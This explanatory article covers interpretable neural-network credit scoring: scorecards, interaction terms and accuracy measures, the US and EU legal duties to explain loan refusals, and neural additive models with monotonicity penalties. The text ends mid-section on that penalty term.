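# Interpretable neural-network credit scoring: additive decomposition, orthogonalisation and the duty to explain lending decisions

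## Credit scores, neural networks and what makes a score readable

Credit scoring is the use of a statistical model to predict whether a borrower will repay. The model takes facts about an applicant, such as late payments and current debts, and returns a number. Lenders use that number to decide whether to lend and, according to *What is a credit score?* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, to help set the interest rate and credit limit. For most of the field's history the model has been a logistic regression, a formula short enough to print on one page. Neural networks can often predict default more accurately, but people can't read their workings in the same way, and lenders must give reasons to the people they refuse and explain the model to the authorities. Interpretable neural-network credit scoring is the attempt to get that accuracy while still meeting those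 duties.

Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large US retail stores and finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks and card issuers had adopted it. When loan officers judged applications by hand, an applicant often had to meet several separate criteria, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and could be rejected for failing one. With a score, strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Scores also separate good risks from bad ones rather well. The best-known US score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850, and by its maker's own figures about 40% of new accounts went seriously bad among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1% among people scoring 760 or above.

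### From variables to a probability of default

What the lender wants from the model is a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a stated period. "Fail" usually means falling 90 days behind. Probabilities are awkward to add up, since a few bad signs could push the total past 100%, so logistic regression does its adding on another scale. The PD divided by the chance of no default gives the odds of default, and the logarithm of the odds is the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The model multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds the results to a starting constant to get the logit, and converts the total back:

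PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Take a lender that looks at only two variables. The first, u, is card utilisation: the balance on an applicant's cards as a share of the credit limit. The second, d, is debt-to-income, the share of income that goes on debt payments. Both are in standard deviations from the average, so u = 1 means utilisation one standard deviation above that of the average applicant. Suppose the fitted formula is

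logit = −4 + 0.8u + 0.5d

The average applicant has u = 0 and d = 0, which gives a logit of −4 and a PD of 1.8%. An applicant with u = 1 and d = 2 has a logit of −4 + 0.8 + 1.0 = −2.2 and a PD of 10%. If the lender refuses anyone with a PD above 12%, this applicant gets the loan.

One more unit of a variable multiplies the odds of default by e raised to that variable's coefficient, with everything else held constant, as Schwartz, Wang and Fang explain in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). Here one more standard deviation of utilisation multiplies the odds by about 2.2 for every applicant, whatever their debts.

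In practice lenders seldom feed raw variables into the regression. They build a scorecard, a table of points. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, follow the usual steps on a public file of 150,000 borrowers. The analyst cuts each variable into ranges and replaces each range with a number that compares its share of good borrowers with its share of bad ones (the "weight of evidence"). A logistic regression then weights the variables, and a final rescaling turns the weights into points, set so that 20 more points double the odds of repayment. Good practice also demands that risk move in one direction as a variable rises, with a few accepted exceptions, so that nobody has to defend a scorecard on which a little more income is bad and a lot more is good. Three of the variables in their hand-built version came out like this:

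| Utilisation | Points | Times 30–59 days late | Points | Monthly income | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | 26 | none | 8 | up to 3,000 | −3 |
| 10–30% | 16 | once | −14 | 3,000–5,000 | −2 |
| 30–60% | 0 | twice or more | −29 | 5,000–7,000 | 0 |
| 60–90% | −15 | | | 7,000–10,000 | 2 |
| 90% or more | −27 | | | 10,000 or more | 5 |
| | | | | not given | 2 |

Someone who has used nearly all of their credit, has paid late once and earns 4,000 a month gets −43 points from these lines. Someone who has used little of their credit, has never paid late and earns more than 10,000 a month gets 39. The gap is 82 points, and anyone can work out by hand from the table that this makes the first person's odds of default about 17 times the second's, if the two are alike on everything else.

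In credit scoring, "readable" mostly means that the table of points is the whole model, so a reader can see from it exactly how the model treats income. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) explains an applicant's low score by comparing their points on each variable with the sample average and taking the largest shortfalls as the reasons.

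A readable score can still be wrong. Bücker and colleagues give the example of a variable that records whether a loan has a second debtor. Lenders often asked for a second debtor when the applicant alone looked too weak, so loans with two debtors may default more often in the historical data. A model fitted to that data will improve the score when the second debtor drops out, which is absurd as lending policy. A scorecard shows this effect on its own line, so a reviewer has a fair chance of catching it.

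### What a neural network adds, and what it costs

The usual complaint about logistic regression is that it allows only straight-line effects. For scorecards this is half true. Cutting utilisation into five ranges already lets its effect bend. What a sum of separate effects can't express is an interaction, an effect of one variable that depends on the value of another. High utilisation may be a mild warning for someone with few debts and a serious one for someone whose income is already spoken for. Add such a term to the example:

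logit = −4 + 0.8u + 0.5d + 0.6ud

For the applicant with u = 1 and d = 2, the new term adds 1.2 to the logit, which rises from −2.2 to −1.0. The PD rises from 10% to 27%, and the lender now refuses. One more standard deviation of utilisation multiplies the odds of default by 2.2 for a person with average debts, but by 7.4 at d = 2. The largest of the three contributions, the 1.2, belongs to neither utilisation nor debt-to-income alone, which will make the refusal harder to explain.

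An analyst who suspected this interaction could add it to the regression, and the formula would stay readable. But it is hard to know which interactions to add. The home-equity data that Bücker and colleagues used have 23 variables, which makes 253 possible pairs and 1,771 possible triples. The industry has long dealt with this by splitting borrowers into groups and fitting a scorecard for each, which is a coarse way of letting one variable change the effect of others. The points can then differ between, say, people with and without a serious default on file. The standard FICO model had ten such scorecards in 2007.

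A neural network can learn curves and interactions without anyone listing them beforehand. It consists of layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing any negative result with zero. One unit is enough to produce an interaction. For example, if a unit computes u + d − 2 and replaces negative results with zero, raising u from 0 to 1 has no effect on the output when d = 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when d = 2. A network combines hundreds or thousands of such units, and training adjusts all their weights at once, so the network can approximate almost any curve or interaction in the data. The last layer still adds up to a logit, which is converted to a PD, so a logistic regression is in effect a network without the middle layers.

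Those middle layers make the network hard to read. Their weights apply to sums of sums rather than to income or late payments, so no single weight means anything alone. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) even say in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to combinations of its inputs.

The other attraction of networks is that they can use data that doesn't fit in a table. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, point out that logistic regression has no natural way to take in transaction histories, text or images. The digital bank Revolut has trained a family of networks, with between 10 million and a billion parameters, on raw sequences of banking events. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, report that a simple linear model on top of the network's output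 performs well at tasks that include credit scoring, though they publish only relative gains. As in logistic regression, the final step is a sum with a coefficient for every term. But a sum is readable only if its terms mean something to the reader, and these terms are unnamed coordinates that the network produced.

A milder version of the same problem arises when a lender feeds a network's score into an ordinary regression. *DefaultGNN* (2026) describes a network trained on records of which firms buy from and sell to each other. The paper combines the network's score with a rating agency's existing score in a logistic regression and simulates approvals at a fixed risk threshold. The share of companies approved rose from 51.57% to 58.52%, with the default rate among them unchanged at 0.41%. For sole proprietors, the approval rate rose from 36.13% to 47.24%, and defaults fell slightly. Those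 are large gains for the small firms that ordinary financial indicators describe badly. But a firm rejected because of the network's score learns only that the score was low.

### Two ways to measure accuracy

Claims that one model beats another mostly rest on two numbers. The first is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter is scored as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Suppose a model gives PDs of 60% and 20% to two borrowers who default, and PDs of 5%, 10% and 30% to three who repay. Of the six pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the model ranks five correctly. It gets one wrong because it gave a defaulter 20% and a non-defaulter 30%. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

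The AUC depends only on the order of the PDs. Halving all five leaves it at 0.83, although the PDs are now far too low, which would matter a good deal to a lender that refuses applicants above 12% or sets interest rates by risk. The Brier score does change. It is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, with 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, so lower is better. For the same five borrowers the errors are 0.4, 0.8, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and the average of their squares is 0.18. Halving the PDs raises it to 0.27. The Brier score also depends on how common default is. If 7% of borrowers default, a useless model that gives everyone a PD of 7% scores 0.065, so a low score means little unless it is compared with another model's score on the same data.

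The AUC and the Brier score can change by very different amounts. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) adds a correction built from decision trees to a logistic regression and tests the combined model on East African survey data, using bank-account ownership as a proxy for creditworthiness. The AUC rose by only 0.015, to 0.869, while the Brier score fell from 0.158 to 0.085. Much of that fall may have little to do with the trees, because the original regression gave extra weight to the rarer outcome during fitting, which distorts its probabilities, and the combined model was recalibrated in a separate step.

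### Who has to be able to read it

Applicants, validators and supervisors (the public authorities that oversee banks) need different things from an "explanation" of a credit model. An applicant wants to know what counted against them in a single decision. A validator, a specialist inside the bank who did not build the model, has to establish that it is sound before the bank relies on it and while it is in use. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, also sort the requirements by stakeholder. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mainly distinguish local explanations, which concern a single output and matter most to customers, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour and matter to developers, validators and regulators. A list of the main drivers may provide the local explanation but not the global one. Jung and Bracke (2019)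 observe on the Bank of England's staff blog that a bank manager or regulator may also want to understand the model's underlying mechanics.

The two-variable example raises very different questions for the applicant, the validator and the supervisor. The refused applicant wants to know how to interpret the 1.2. A validator would notice that the effect of utilisation, 0.8 + 0.6d, turns negative once d falls below about −1.3, which the applicant has no reason to care about. Heavier card use then counts in favour of people with very little debt, and somebody has to find out whether that pattern is real or an accident of fitting. The supervisor will want to know whether the bank noticed this reversal.

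There are two broad ways to satisfy these people. A model can be readable by construction, like a scorecard, in which case the explanation and the model are the same object. Or the lender can train whatever predicts best and compute an explanation afterwards with a separate method, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known. Medina-Olivares and colleagues state the weakness of the second route: the explanation is not the fitted function itself, and can be informative about the model in general while being wrong about the one decision in dispute. (Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call the first property interpretability and the second explainability, but usage varies, and some official bodies define the words the other way round.)

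Semi-structured models, which add a neural part to a set of ordinary coefficients, fall between the two. Their published coefficients can be correct and still mislead a reader about the decision. If the lender publishes the coefficients −4, 0.8 and 0.5 and leaves the interaction to the network, a reader who works through them for the applicant with u = 1 and d = 2 gets a PD of 10% and an approval, while the full model gives 27% and a refusal.

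### Why logistic regression stayed

Bücker and colleagues give three reasons why logistic regression remained the industry standard: auditors already know how to read it, the regular monitoring that regulators require can be done one variable at a time, and a refusal is easy to break down because the score is a sum. The gain from switching is also sometimes small. On their home-equity data, the complex models did only slightly better than a carefully built scorecard, and the best result came from a logistic regression that used smooth curves instead of ranges. Kanziga and colleagues found a bigger gap on Taiwanese credit-card data, where their hybrid beat plain logistic regression by 0.057 AUC.

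Banks that move on from older credit-scoring models have mostly not moved to neural networks. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors held with 13 banks in 2025. The banks' credit scoring ran mainly on models built from decision trees, and they used neural networks mostly for fraud detection. The annex, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025), adds that banks tend to run the new models alongside the old ones, at least at first, partly for reassurance about explanations. Six banks called their AI credit scoring fully explainable and three called it partly explainable, but they had no common definition of the term.

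## The explanations a lender owes a declined applicant

The full model in the two-variable example refuses an applicant whose card utilisation is one standard deviation above average and whose debt-to-income ratio is two standard deviations above. The United States and the European Union require different explanations of this refusal, and a letter that meets one requirement can fail the other. In the United States, the lender must name the main reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, it must explain how it used the applicant's data to reach the result, in most cases only if the applicant asks.

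### Specific reasons under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. Under them, a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse-action notice, which states its reasons, within 30 days of receiving a complete application. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, from Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for banks, notes that the lender may instead tell applicants that they have the right to request the reasons. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

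The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones for the refusal. The rule, as quoted on the compliance site BankersOnline, explicitly bars a lender from saying that it refused because of its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender that feeds a network's output into its decision as a single number therefore can't give a low network score as the reason, however accurate the network is.

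Most of the detail is in *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

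That last point makes the US test easier to pass than it looks. In the example, a letter that lists "card utilisation" and "debt-to-income ratio" names every factor the model scored, so it passes without mentioning the interaction, even though the interaction contributed most to the refusal. With fifty variables, the lender must decide how much of each interaction to assign to each variable before it can tell which four matter most, and a mistake there can put the wrong reason in the letter.

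Suppose the coefficients of a semi-structured model cover utilisation and debt-to-income, but the neural part also reads the age of the applicant's newest account, and this age pushed the PD over 12%. A letter based on the coefficients alone would omit a principal reason. The commentary does let a lender look at only part of its process when a loan officer reviews applications that have already passed a credit score. The reasons then come from whichever stage the applicant failed. But both parts of a semi-structured model feed one score, so the lender has to look for reasons in both.

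Lenders decline some applications without using the model. A lender that automatically declines anyone with a bankruptcy on file must disclose the bankruptcy as the reason. A lender also can't call an application incomplete if it had enough information to make a decision and made one.

The commentary gives lenders two methods for choosing reasons from a credit score. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, taken either over all applicants or over those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if it produces substantially similar results. All of this assumes that each factor has its own score, as it does in a scorecard. A neural network has no such scores, so the lender has to construct them with a separate method and has no official result to compare them with. Neither the regulation nor the commentary contains guidance on how to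 do this.

### The separate duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers decisions that draw on a consumer report, the file that a credit bureau sells to lenders. Its notice rules bind any person who takes adverse action based on such a report, whereas ECOA's bind only creditors. A lender that used a credit score must disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

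The CFPB commentary states that this list does not satisfy ECOA, although lenders can easily mistake it for the reasons that ECOA requires. ECOA requires the principal reasons for the lender's decision, and the key factors explain only the credit score. Suppose a lender refuses someone mainly because of their debt-to-income ratio. US credit bureau scores don't use income, so the bureau's key factors can't include that ratio. They might instead be high card balances and a short credit history. Both might be true, but the applicant would still not know why the lender refused.

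The two laws also differ on newer kinds of data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a borrower's rights after a refusal over rental history depend on how the lender obtained the record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. The article also covers remarks in November by Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr, who warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A notice of reasons is poorly suited to catching this, because "rental history" can be the specific, accurate and principal reason for a refusal, and so pass every test above, while standing in for something the lender may not lawfully use.

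### What became of the CFPB's circulars

In May 2022 the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that a lender can't justify a failure to give reasons by claiming that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted in ABA Banking Journal (2022), a bankers' trade publication. In a footnote that was about the closest it came to a rule on method, the bureau wrote that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

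In September 2023 the CFPB issued a second circular, on the sample forms that come with Regulation B (CFPB, 2023). The forms have a checklist of common reasons, and lenders had been tempted to tick the nearest one. The CFPB said that lenders must give the factors they actually considered, even if those aren't on the checklist, and that a reason can't be too broad. Compliance Alliance, which advises banks, reprints an example in which a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's "insufficient credit references". The CFPB applied the same rule to data on people's spending, where "purchasing history" alone would probably be too vague. This standard is demanding for a network trained on raw banking events, since the lender would have to say what kind of purchases counted against the customer.

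In early 2025 CFPB examiners reported that some car lenders had not validated that their processes for selecting reasons gave accurate results, according to a review by the law firm Hudson Cook. Such a lender cannot know whether its letters are correct.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance* page). The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general grounds and doesn't criticise either circular in particular. According to the notice, the CFPB now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, is cutting back its own enforcement, and sees no reliance by the public that would compel it to keep the documents. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", pending a review.

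The withdrawal probably changed little in law for a lender with a neural network. The circulars interpreted ECOA and Regulation B, and both remain in place, as does the official commentary. A lender that can't identify its reasons still can't describe them accurately. But the CFPB also announced that it would not prioritise enforcement against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance, so a breach is less likely to lead to federal penalties. Private lawsuits remain possible. The National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit that writes manuals for consumer lawyers, published an article on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025).

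*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column for mortgage lenders, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of May 2026 with the same message as the 2022 document. No such circular appears in *Recent updates*, the CFPB's running list of publications. The list may not cover circulars, or the column may have misdated the 2022 document, so lenders would be unwise to rely on the column.

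### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB issued two rules on Regulation B in spring 2026. Its summary of them, in *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to the notice of reasons. The April rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even if nobody intended them. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. The May rule concerns the data on small-business lending that lenders report to the government. It dropped the requirement to report reasons for denial, but the applicant's right to be given those reasons is in a separate provision.

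The April rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It affects neural credit models indirectly, because the effects test was one of the main reasons for lenders to search their models for proxies of the kind Barr described. It is uncertain whether the change will last. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks a federal court to decide that question. Two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, are among the co-plaintiffs.

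### Colorado's duty to show the data

Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

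A duty to show data differs from a duty to give reasons. For the two-variable model, the lender would hand over two numbers, and an applicant whose debts were wrong on file could spot the error at once. The reasons required by federal law might not be enough to reveal it, since "debt-to-income ratio" doesn't tell the applicant which ratio the lender used. For a network that reads years of transactions, the duty to show data could produce thousands of lines with no indication of which ones mattered. The lender could comply with this part of the law without understanding its model.

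### Data protection law in the European Union

European applicants rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data and therefore protects individuals, including sole traders, but not companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under the right of access in Article 15, someone subject to such a decision can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

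For years both articles had a gap. A credit agency could argue that it had made no decision because it only calculated the score, while the lender often didn't know how the agency had calculated it and so had no logic to disclose.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed most of this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Article 22 can therefore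 apply to the agency even when the lender refuses the loan.

The SCHUFA judgment also bears on a lender's own models. A bank that has a loan officer confirm each refusal may consider its decisions not solely automated, but the judgment makes that view risky if the officer nearly always follows the score. The Court did not say how often an officer must depart from the score for the decision to count as human.

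### What counts as an explanation: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The SCHUFA case settled who owes the information, and on 27 February 2025 the Court decided what it must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check found her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment, and a court agreed that its explanation was inadequate. The dispute reached Luxembourg when the customer tried to enforce that ruling.

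The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the particular result. Merely handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step of the process. Both can be complete and correct, but the applicant cannot use them to understand or challenge the decision.

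Even if a model is interpretable by design, sending an applicant the formula and its coefficients probably does not answer a request for an explanation. A logit of −4 + 0.8u + 0.5d + 0.6ud is short by technical standards, but most applicants would learn nothing from it, so the lender has to put it into terms they can understand.

The Court suggested that an acceptable translation could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the example, with the debt-to-income ratio unchanged, the applicant would have got the loan if utilisation had been half a standard deviation above average instead of one, which gives a PD of 11.9%. With utilisation unchanged, the debt-to-income ratio would have had to fall from two standard deviations above average to a little under 1.1. Most applicants would find either explanation useful, and both depend on the interaction,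 so a lender couldn't have worked them out from the structured part alone.

But the example already has two answers, and a combination of smaller changes in both variables is a third. With fifty variables there are many more. The Court did not decide which change the lender should report, whether the applicant must realistically be able to make it, or whether a list of the main factors would also be enough.

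A lender cannot refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. If a company argues that an explanation would expose protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in access in the individual case. The Court rejected a national rule that would automatically exclude access whenever a business secret is at stake. A lender that buys its model from a vendor therefore needs a contract that allows disclosure to an authority.

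US and EU law differ most clearly on this point. A US lender can give "Card utilisation; debt-to-income ratio" as its reasons, because it need not say how a factor affected the decision. In Europe that answer would probably be inadequate, because it identifies the data without explaining how the lender used them. Conversely, a good European explanation of how one change would have altered the result might name only one of several principal reasons, which would breach Regulation B.

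### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Two further EU laws also cover decisions that are not solely automated. Member states have had to apply the revised Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages. Whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Because the assessment need only involve automated processing, a lender can't avoid this duty by having a loan officer make the final decision, so much of the argument over SCHUFA no longer matters for ordinary consumer loans.

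A lender that turns down an application must also tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, mention that the assessment used automated processing and that the consumer can have a person assess it. Applicants get the explanation itself only if they ask for it. Regulation B, by contrast, requires the lender to at least offer the reasons in every notice of refusal.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes systems for assessing the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. The developer must make such a system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output, and people must be able to oversee it. Article 86 entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the lender of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right also applies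 when a person makes the decision on the basis of the system's output.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive largely provides one for ordinary consumer loans, and the GDPR provides one for solely automated decisions. Article 86 therefore adds most for mortgages, where a loan officer typically takes part in the decision and the directive doesn't apply.

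It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect than what it requires. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied both Article 86 and the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The postponed chapter contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, though not Article 86 itself. An applicant who invoked Article 86 before December 2027 could therefore expect a dispute over whether it applied yet.

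The Act's definition of an AI system depends on the capability to infer. A neural network meets this definition, but it is disputed whether an ordinary logistic regression scorecard does. If scorecards fall outside the definition, a lender would take on the Act's duties by adding even a small neural component to its regression.

### Where the texts leave the method open

None of these laws prescribes a method of explanation, forbids an unrestricted neural network or obliges a lender to prefer an additive model. They don't mention SHAP, LIME or orthogonalisation. The commentary to Regulation B comes closest to prescribing a method, with two averaging methods that suit scorecards. The change-in-data explanation from the Dun & Bradstreet case is only a suggestion, and the AI Act only refers to interpretation tools that help the people who oversee a system. The laws do require the reasons or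 explanation to match what the model did with this applicant's data, and the lender must show that they do.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Required content | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of reasons (ECOA and Regulation B) | Lender to refused applicant, within 30 days | Specific principal reasons, from factors actually scored | "Score too low"; a checklist reason that wasn't the real one; leaving out a principal reason because the neural part produced it |
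| Score disclosure (FCRA) | User of a consumer report to the person refused | Source of the report; any credit score used and its key factors | Not naming the supplier; omitting the score |
| Colorado's AI law, from 1 January 2027 | Bank to customer | Use of AI; data behind the denial; a way to correct errors | Withholding data that the model used |
| Access to the logic (GDPR, Article 15) | Lender or credit agency to the person, on request | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Sending only a formula; refusing outright because of trade secrets |
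| Explanation and review (Consumer Credit Directive) | Lender to consumer, on request | Logic, risks and effect of the automated processing; human review | Refusing because a loan officer took the final decision |
| Explanation of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Lender to affected person | Role of the AI system; main elements of the decision | Describing the system in general but not the decision |

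## Choosing a readable form for a neural credit model

A lender's choice of model largely determines how hard its decisions will be to explain. The commentary to Regulation B assumes that each factor has its own score, but most neural networks don't score factors separately. Those that do can't represent certain patterns. A lender first needs to know whether a neural network would improve on its current model, and then whether its data contain those patterns.

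### Is a network worth having?

For a decade, the strongest methods on tabular loan data have been ensembles, which combine many models, usually small decision trees. Kanziga and colleagues report that when Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods in 2015, ensembles led by 0.03 to 0.05 AUC. Neural networks did not win that comparison, and they still mostly fall short of ensembles when a lender trains them on its own data.

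*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data with between 1,000 and 532,428 borrowers. CatBoost, a popular version of boosted trees (each tree corrects the errors of those before it), had an average AUC of 0.750. No network trained in the ordinary way did better. The four methods ahead of CatBoost were all tabular foundation models, networks that their makers have already trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. The lender gives such a network a table of past borrowers with their outcomes, adds the new applicants, and gets back probabilities of default in one pass, without doing any training itself. The best of the four, TabPFN-3, averaged 0.764.

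How much any of this is worth depends on how many borrowers and how many defaults the lender has:

| Test | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 borrowers, nine datasets | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% default rate, six datasets | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% default rate, six datasets | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

With 750 borrowers, boosted trees barely beat logistic regression. On the six large datasets they beat it by 0.054, but logistic regression was slightly ahead after the researchers deleted defaulters until only one remained per 400 borrowers. TabPFN-3 led throughout, but its lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 at 750 borrowers to 0.009 at 30,000.

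TabPFN-3's PDs were too low on average in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points overall, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. Recalibration can probably fix this bias. Explaining the model's predictions is harder, because each one depends on the whole table of past borrowers. The lender has no fixed coefficients to publish, and the reasons for a refusal might change when the lender updates the table.

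The gap between logistic regression and other methods also depends partly on how the variables are prepared. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) compared many methods on the 23-variable home-equity data that Bücker and colleagues also used, once with the original variables and once with the variables cut into ranges. Every method improved with ranges, and the differences between methods then nearly disappeared. So a benchmark that gives logistic regression raw variables understates what a scorecard can do. Differences can be small even without ranges. Schwartz and colleagues trained on loans from the lending platform Lending Club up to July 2015 and tested on later ones, and logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.665, compared with 0.669 for boosted trees.

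A lender with a few thousand borrowers and a well-built scorecard can therefore reasonably keep using the scorecard. A network makes more sense for a lender that also wants to use text or transaction histories.

### One small network per variable

The simplest readable network is the neural additive model. It gives every variable its own small network and adds up the outputs:

logit = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

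Each f can be almost any curve, and because it has only one input, the lender can plot it. Together, the p plots show the whole model. The model is a scorecard with curves in place of ranges, and the contribution of an applicant's utilisation is the height of the utilisation curve at that value.

*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) tests this form on two public datasets, with only two hidden units in each small network. The Taiwan data cover 30,000 credit-card customers, and Give Me Some Credit covers 120,969 borrowers after incomplete records are removed.

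| AUC | Logistic regression | Full network | Neural additive model | Monotonic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan cards | 0.736 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.779 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The additive model equalled the full network on both. On the Taiwan test set, logistic regression flagged 368 of the 1,623 defaulters, the full network 593 and the additive model 580. The two networks also wrongly flagged about twice as many good customers as logistic regression did. Logistic regression seems to have missed curvature rather than interactions. But it had only straight-line effects, so the comparison doesn't show how far the networks would beat a scorecard that divides each variable into ranges. The differences of 0.003 in the table are too small to mean much.

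An additive model can't represent the term 0.6ud in the two-variable example. It can only adjust its curves for utilisation and debt-to-income to be about right on average, which leaves the largest errors on applicants who are unusual in both.

Plots of the curves can also mislead, because they are usually drawn from a sample of points and can miss a sharp dip between two of them. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the home-equity data, in which a reader of the plots might conclude that one variable alone guarantees the decision, when small changes in two others could reverse it. To address this, the paper proposes an algorithm that finds the smallest set of variables which, held at the applicant's values, provably fixes the decision however the others vary within a given distance. This search is usually impractical for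 an ordinary network, but the additive form makes it feasible because the algorithm can bound each curve separately.

### Forcing risk to move in the right direction

An additive model can still learn a curve that slopes in the wrong direction. In the Taiwan data, the default rate rises with the number of months a customer is behind, up to three, and then falls at four. Chen and Ye suggest that debt collectors may have recovered some of the worst accounts, or that lenders had already screened out people with bad records. Their unconstrained model learned the dip, so going from three months behind to four improved the score, which would make a reason letter based on that curve absurd.

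The cure is to penalise wrong slopes during training. For each variable that should only raise risk, the training loss gets an extra term:

λ × Σ max(0, −f′(x))²

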